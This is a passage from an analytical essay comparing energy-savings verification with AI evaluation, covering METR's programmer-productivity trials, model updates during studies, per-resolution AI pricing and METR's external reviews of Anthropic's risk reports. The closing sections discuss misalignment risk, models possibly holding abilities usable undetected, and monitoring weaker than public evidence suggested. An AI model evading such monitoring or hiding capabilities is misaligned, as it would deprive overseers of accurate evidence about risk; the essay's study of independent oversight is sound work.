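|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| New trial, returning participants | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New trial, new participants | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The new trial's intervals include zero, but METR is more concerned about the programmers and tasks missing from the data. More programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of the participants who answered its surveys, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI, although METR thinks the main reason was that they expected more from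 the tools.

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that take equally long without AI. AI shortens 60 of them by 5 percent and the other 40 by 50 percent, an average of 23 percent. If the programmer submits all of the first 60 but only 10 of the others, the average for the submitted tasks is only about 11 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after the programmer has chosen what to submit.

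Other problems arose after the assignment. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Participants who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some participants also wrote more documentation or tests in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

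METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI now speeds programmers up more than in early 2025. It calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Subtracting the first two results in the table gives an apparent improvement of 37 percentage points, but six of the original participants didn't return, the pay was lower, and people had become more selective about their tasks.

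Every alternative that METR is considering has drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they cost more per hour and can't show how people work over several months. If METR set the tasks, participants couldn't hold any back, but the trial would lose much of the realism of people working on their own projects. If METR assigned each person to work only with AI or only without it, participants would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

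One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested making more use of staggered releases of new products, like the rollout to customer-support agents. Staggered releases don't require anyone to give up the AI they already have. But they measure the effect of the new tool compared with existing ones, so they can't replace a comparison with no AI.

### Where the comparison with buildings fails

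A new server room and an update to an AI model can produce the same sudden shift in the data. The server room is unrelated to the cooling upgrade, and an engineer can meter it separately. A model update changes the system under test, so it isn't a non-routine event by the definition used for energy. The provider also may not disclose it. An undisclosed update is like a manufacturer changing a chiller's control software halfway through the year without telling the building's owner.

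Whether evaluators should correct for an update depends on the decision the result will inform. A company renewing a subscription will receive future updates, so it may want an average that includes updates. A regulator deciding whether a particular version is safe needs to know the effect of that version. Engineers always have to correct for the server room, because its energy use is never part of the cooling upgrade's savings.

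Correcting for an AI update is also harder. Engineers can add the server room's 60 MWh to the baseline, but an update might speed up writing, slow down data analysis and increase refusals, all by unknown amounts. Evaluators can split the results at the date of the update and estimate the effect of AI before and after it. If the two halves are the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the estimates is twice the margin for the whole trial. METR's estimate for its new participants has a margin of about 12 percentage points. In a trial of that size, an update would have to change the effect of AI by about 24 points before evaluators could distinguish the change from chance.

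### Fixed versions, change logs and results with and without adjustment

Because updates are hard to correct for, it is better to prevent them during a trial. The experts proposed that providers guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study, with identifiers for both the model and the settings around it. Researchers could use sensitive versions in a secure environment. A provider might still have to repair a dangerous fault during the trial. Results for a fixed version can also be out of date by the time they are published, but readers would know which system they describe.

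If the system has to change, the evaluators need a log of what changed, when, and for which participants. They can also check for changes the provider hasn't disclosed by sending the model the same 400 requests every day. A rise in refusals from 5 to 15 percent would stand out clearly from chance variation, and a change-point search could find the date. These daily tests can't show how much the change affected the participants' work.

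Evaluators should also agree before a trial on how to handle foreseeable changes. The plan could require separate results for before and after an update, and keep control participants in the main analysis even if they used AI. It should set the same standard of evidence for adjustments whether they make the AI look better or worse. In a misuse trial, an adjustment that makes a model look less dangerous needs particular scrutiny.

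Finally, evaluators should publish the results with and without adjustments. The office building shows a saving of 30 MWh with the adjustment and a loss of 30 MWh without it, so the owner would know to check the estimate for the server room before paying the contractor. METR can't calculate an exact adjustment because nobody timed the tasks that programmers held back, but it could show the results under different assumptions. Suppose those tasks would have made up 20 percent of the new participants' total working time without AI. If AI would have shortened them by 10 percent, the overall time saving would be about 5 percent instead of 4. If it would have shortened them by 60 percent, the saving would be about 15 percent. Asking programmers to list the tasks they hold back and roughly estimate how long each would take would require little effort and give a better figure than the assumed 20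 percent.

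## Attribution, incentives and independent verification

Adjusting for weather and unrelated events can show how much less energy a site used after a project, but not who caused the saving. Suppose a factory owner buys an efficient air compressor and gets a $5,000 rebate from the local utility. The compressor saves the same amount of energy whether or not the rebate changed the owner's mind. If the owner would have bought it anyway, the $5,000 paid by the utility's other customers saved no additional energy.

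### Gross and net savings

Gross savings are the change in energy use at the sites that took part in a program. Net savings are the savings that the program caused. To calculate net savings, evaluators start with gross savings and subtract those of free riders, who would have done the same thing without the program. They then add spillover, the savings that the program caused but didn't pay for, as when someone insulates a house after seeing a neighbor's lower bills.

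If a program has gross savings of 100 units, free riders account for 30 percent of them and spillover adds 10 percent, then

net savings = 100 − 30 + 10 = 80 units

Suppose the program cost $4,000. That is $40 per gross unit and $50 per net unit. If free riders accounted for half the gross savings, the net figure would fall to 60 units and the cost per net unit would rise to $67, even though the meter readings would be the same.

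Many participants are only partly free riders. If the factory owner would have bought the same compressor two years later, the program can claim only the first two years of savings.

### How evaluators estimate the shares

The cheapest method is to survey participants about what they would have done without the rebate. Evaluators sometimes also ask contractors and equipment sellers. The answers can understate the rebate's effect, because some people like to think they would have made the sensible choice unaided, or overstate it, because others want the rebate to continue. SEE Action's *Energy Efficiency Program Impact Evaluation Guide* (2012), from a network that the US government supports, also lists a stipulated ratio, which the parties agree on instead of commissioning a new study.

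Evaluators can instead compare participants with people who didn't take part, or with people in an area that had no program. Suppose 60 percent of households insulate their homes when a program is running and 20 percent would have done so without it. The program's true effect is 40 percentage points. If the comparison group saw the program's advertisements and 30 percent of it insulated, the measured effect is 30 points. The comparison also fails if participants were already more interested in saving energy than nonparticipants.

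Randomization works well for home energy reports, letters that show households their past energy use and suggest ways to cut it. The utility randomly chooses who gets the letters, then compares everyone it chose, including those who threw the letters away or opted out, with everyone it didn't. Households that don't get the letters are unlikely to be influenced by the program.

### Whether the baseline can be known

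Most programs can't keep a comparison group unaffected like this. *The inscrutable baseline and the problem of attribution* (Waite, 2024) argues that their net savings therefore often cannot be known. Most programs are open to everyone in the target market, and many US states require utilities to pursue all cost-effective savings, so utilities advertise as widely as possible. That leaves nobody whose behavior shows what would have happened without the program.

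Randomizing at a later stage doesn't fully solve the problem. If a utility recruits applicants and then rejects some at random, those people have already heard the sales pitch, and some will buy the equipment because of it. If the utility instead gives a random group extra encouragement to join, it learns only about the people who needed that encouragement. Those who would have joined the ordinary program anyway may have responded quite differently.

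This objection is weaker for the Michigan weatherization experiment, even though it used random encouragement. Fewer than 1 percent of households that weren't encouraged took part, so the program hardly affected the comparison group. The objection would be much stronger for a rebate that half of all buyers already claim.

Waite accepts that engineers can estimate gross savings without bias, because they understand what determines a chiller's energy use. Nobody has a comparable understanding of why people buy chillers. The US Department of Energy's Uniform Methods Project reflects this difference. It recommends protocols for gross savings, but its chapter on net savings only describes what evaluators do.

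Evaluators who still estimate net savings reply that they can use several methods and see where the results agree. Experts surveyed by ACEEE in 2014 considered all the common methods acceptable and called combining them the best practice, although they disagreed about whether net savings were the right measure. Waite objects that the methods rest on different assumptions and measure different things, so agreement between them doesn't confirm that any of them is right.

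That objection is sound, but a regulator still has to decide whether to continue the program, and ignoring free riders means assuming there are none. Suppose the estimated share of free riders is 30 percent from a survey and 45 percent from a comparison group. The regulator can test the decision against both figures instead of averaging them, which would make little sense. Leaving spillover aside, a program whose gross benefits are three times its cost is worthwhile at either figure. If the benefits are 1.6 times the cost, the program is worthwhile only at 30 percent, so a better study would be worth paying for.

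### What people would have done without the AI product

AI companies rarely separate gross from net effects. Suppose an employer buys 1,000 licences for an AI assistant, and each user saves 2 hours a week. The gross saving is 2,000 hours. If 400 of those users would otherwise have used a free chatbot and saved 1.5 hours each, the assistant gave them only half an hour more. The net saving is

600 × 2 + 400 × 0.5 = 1,400 hours

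If licence holders also taught useful methods to colleagues who then saved 100 hours, this spillover would raise the figure to 1,500.

Some tasks would have been automated even without AI. Suppose an AI system saves a finance department 500 hours a year on invoices, but the department had already planned to install ordinary software that would have saved 400 of those hours each year from the second year on. Over three years, the AI system saves 1,500 hours gross and 700 hours net.

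A government that subsidizes AI for small firms could measure the net effect by choosing among applicants at random. Some losing firms would buy the tool with their own money, which would show how many winners were free riders. But the program's publicity may have persuaded some of those losers to buy, and the government would wrongly count them as evidence of free riding. An employer that sends reminders to a random half of its licence holders would have the other problem that Waite describes, because it would learn only about staff who need a reminder to use the tool.

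As in misuse trials, the right baseline depends on the question. It should include free chatbots when an employer is choosing between two vendors, but not when an economist is measuring the effect of AI as a whole on productivity.

### How payment affects claims

A performance contract ties payment to results, so the contractor has reason to install equipment that works, but also to prefer a high baseline and favorable adjustments. The customer has the opposite interest in those figures and can dispute them.

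Energy prices can cause a dispute even when both sides agree on how much energy was saved. If a project saves 100 MWh and the price rises from $100 to $120 per MWh, the contractor appears to have saved the customer $12,000 instead of $10,000, even though it did nothing more. EVO therefore requires the parties to state in advance which prices they will use and what happens if prices change.

Utility programs lack these opposing interests. A household that got a cheap lamp has no reason to question the utility's estimate of the energy saved, and the customers who fund the program rarely see the calculation. Regulators have to represent those customers, and some also reward the utility for savings, because it otherwise loses revenue when customers use less energy.

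California's rewards to utilities for 2006 to 2008 show how much money can depend on an estimate of energy savings. In 2007 the state's Public Utilities Commission decided that a utility would earn 9 percent of its programs' net benefits if it reached 85 percent of its savings goals, and 12 percent if it reached all of them. Between 65 and 85 percent it would earn nothing, and below 65 percent it would pay a penalty.

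With a threshold like this, small measurement choices can be worth millions of dollars. Suppose a utility has a goal of 1,000 gigawatt-hours of net savings, gross savings of 1,200 and net benefits of $400 million. If a survey estimates that free riders account for 29 percent of the gross savings, the utility's net savings are 852 and it earns a $36 million reward. If the estimate is 30 percent, its net savings are 840 and it earns nothing.

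The commission's evaluators found much lower savings than the utilities had claimed, partly because the evaluators had revised the assumptions about efficient lamps and free riders. The utilities said it was unfair to judge them by assumptions that changed after they had planned the programs and spent the money. Consumer advocates objected to paying for savings that the evaluators couldn't confirm. The commission paid the utilities about $210 million in three installments between 2008 and 2010, and based the last one largely on the earlier planning assumptions. Some utilities later agreed to return part of the money.

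Both objections were reasonable. A utility can't plan around a number that someone will change afterwards, but customers shouldn't have to pay for a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The commission could have avoided much of the dispute by deciding which assumptions it would update before the programs began.

### AI services priced per resolved case

Some AI vendors now also charge by result. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, set a price of 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent Fin resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help.

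The second condition favors the vendor because it counts customers who gave up. The price is also not adjusted for a baseline, so the vendor charges for every resolved case, including those that customers would have solved by reading the help page.

Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a month and the agent resolves 6,000 by the vendor's definition, at 99 cents each, for a total of $5,940. If 600 of those customers phone a few days later with the same problem, and another 1,800 would have found the answer on the help page, the agent has resolved 3,600 additional cases. The company therefore pays $1.65 per additional case. That may still be a bargain if a human agent costs $5 per case, but a buyer who compared 99 cents with $5 would overestimate the benefit.

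Payment per case also rewards a vendor for making it harder to reach a human. A buyer could set a maximum for repeat contacts within a week, just as an energy plan sets minimum conditions, and have someone other than the vendor check a sample of conversations.

The buyer could also measure the baseline by sending a random 5 percent of customers to the help page and human agents as before. In this example, 54 percent of customers with the AI agent would solve their problem without staff, compared with 18 percent of the others. With 500 customers in the smaller group, the buyer could estimate the 36-point difference to within about 3.5 points. If the contract tied the price to that difference, the vendor would earn nothing for cases that would have been solved anyway.

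Paying per resolved case still has a clear advantage over paying for a claimed productivity gain. The buyer can check the transcript of every case for errors, but there is no record of the hours that staff saved.

### Plans agreed before the work starts

The main protection against favorable choices is to make them before anyone knows the result. In a performance contract, EVO requires the parties to agree on the measurement plan when they approve the contract or before the contractor installs the equipment. Its 2020 working draft lists 14 required parts:

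- an overview of the site and project, the purpose and expected saving of each measure, and the chosen option and measurement boundary
- the baseline period with its energy use and operating conditions, the reporting period, the basis for adjustments and the method of calculation
- energy prices, meter specifications, responsibility for the data, expected accuracy and the budget for measurement
- the format of reports and the procedures for quality assurance

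The plan also limits what the parties can claim later. If they measure the saving in the first year but assume it for the second, the second year's report does not follow the protocol.

AI researchers have a similar tool in preregistration, filing a trial's design and planned analysis in a public registry before collecting data. It is one of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* instead covers benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to test a model's chemical and biological knowledge. It tells developers what to report about these tests but doesn't judge whether the tests themselves are good.

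| Subject | Energy measurement plan | Guidelines for AI trials | Reporting standard for AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Past energy use and operating conditions | A justified control condition, with data on participants from before randomization | Human performance, or another comparison with an explanation |
| Standard for success | Expected saving for each measure | One main outcome, fixed in advance | Results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
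| Uncertainty | Expected accuracy | Planned sample size and confidence intervals | Uncertainty and number of test runs |
| Changes | Agreed basis for adjustments | A record of every departure from the plan | Exact model version tested |
| Responsibility | Who collects and analyzes the data | Who made the decisions, who paid and who has a conflict of interest | Who graded the answers |
| Cost of measurement | Required | Not required | Not required |

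The AI documents are stricter in several ways. The trial guidelines call for graders who don't know which participants used AI, for public data and code, and for reports of harm such as lost skills. They also call for researchers to disclose support from a company whose product they are testing. *STREAM* calls for developers to report disagreements about what the results mean and to let an independent body vouch for details too dangerous to publish. EVO's list requires none of this, and an energy plan can remain private between two companies.

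A researcher, however, can preregister a weak control condition without anyone else's consent and then follow the plan perfectly. An energy plan needs the approval of the customer, who will lose money if the baseline is wrong. The AI documents also cover a single trial or model release, whereas an energy plan assigns responsibility for measuring results throughout the contract. An employer that buys an AI system after a good trial has no comparable document obliging anyone to check whether the benefit lasts.

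Meeting the guidelines would be expensive. They recommend a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial would then need about 300 people in each group, instead of about 175, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The stricter threshold protects well against exaggerated benefits, but in a misuse trial it has the same drawback as Amazon's strict rule for material uplift.

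Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges. It cites evidence that the choice of analysis affects results. When other researchers reanalyzed the data behind published findings in the social sciences, 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the same general conclusion, but only 34 percent came close to the original estimate. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the *STREAM* checklist. The reports all came out before the standard, so the comparison can't show whether developers now report more.

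EVO doesn't formally certify plans either. It recommends using a certified professional and having an experienced person review the work, but a project can claim to follow the protocol without outside approval.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI developers have started to let outsiders check some of their safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely to result from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One claim in the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use undetected. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this can't replace an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

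METR provided one in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

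When two people agree on a result, their reasons matter as much as the agreement. Suppose a contractor credits new controls for a low energy bill, while an evaluator credits a mild winter. They agree on this year's bill but should expect different bills next year. Similarly, if the risk from AI is low mainly because models are limited, it may rise as they improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Like an energy evaluator who reads a contractor's full report without visiting the building or seeing the meter data, they could find gaps in the argument but not errors in the measurements. Even this limited access was useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

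Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The veto still gave readers less reason to trust the process, since a company can block an unfavorable review without outsiders knowing it existed.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The better access may have helped METR reach this less favorable finding, but comparing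 the two reviews can't prove that because they covered different risks.

Whether AI is speeding up AI research is also a question of attribution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The acceleration can be estimated by comparing two periods, but attributing it to AI also requires a counterfactual baseline, since more computing power or staff could have sped up the work without any help from AI.

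METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that this amounts to real oversight, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses the social ties, including that it shares a research center with some employees of AI companies. Its critical findings are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but they don't address the objection about authority, since Anthropic can stop giving METR access. An evaluator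 working for California's utility regulator can keep checking a utility even if the utility dislikes the results.

Even an evaluator with full authority would have trouble checking many of the claims. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, points out in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An evaluator can find that a contractor's claim of 150 MWh in savings was off by 50 MWh, but it is much harder to say how wrong a company was when it called a risk "very unlikely" and nothing happened.

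### Whether independent evaluators have reduced overclaiming in energy

Independent evaluators have clearly lowered many claims of energy savings. When a regulator credits a utility with the measured saving instead of the claimed one, the evaluation corrects the claim. There is much less evidence that the prospect of an evaluation makes the original claims more accurate.

California's utilities knew that evaluators would check their custom projects from 2010 to 2012, yet the median commercial project in the sample delivered only 52 percent of its claimed saving. The claims might have been even higher without the checks, but there is no baseline to test this. In the dispute over 2006 to 2008, the commission paid substantial rewards despite the evaluators' lower figures.

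Part of the explanation may be that checking alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a contractor exaggerates a saving by 20 MWh, worth $2,000, and an evaluator checks one project in ten. If the contractor only has to repay the excess when caught, the expected gain from exaggerating is still $1,800. The regulator can remove most of that gain by applying the sample's result to every project. If the sampled projects delivered 60 percent of their claimed savings, the regulator pays for 60 percent of all claimed savings. But this also penalizes contractors whose claims were accurate, unless the regulator calculates a separate rate for each contractor.

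Deterrence also can't correct an honest mistake. The Michigan auditors who relied on faulty software had no obvious reason to think their projections were too high. Evaluators help most with such errors by giving forecasters the measured results. In the New York study, adjusting the software to past bills helped improve savings estimates. This is better evidence for giving forecasters feedback than the California record offers for deterrence.

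Regulators could test whether the prospect of independent measurement deters contractors from exaggerating energy savings. They could tell a random half of contractors in advance that an independent evaluator will meter all their projects, then meter a sample of the other half's projects without warning. If the first group's claims were closer to the measured savings, the warning would have made them more accurate. AI buyers could run the same test on vendors who charge per resolved case, with little extra work because the transcripts already exist.
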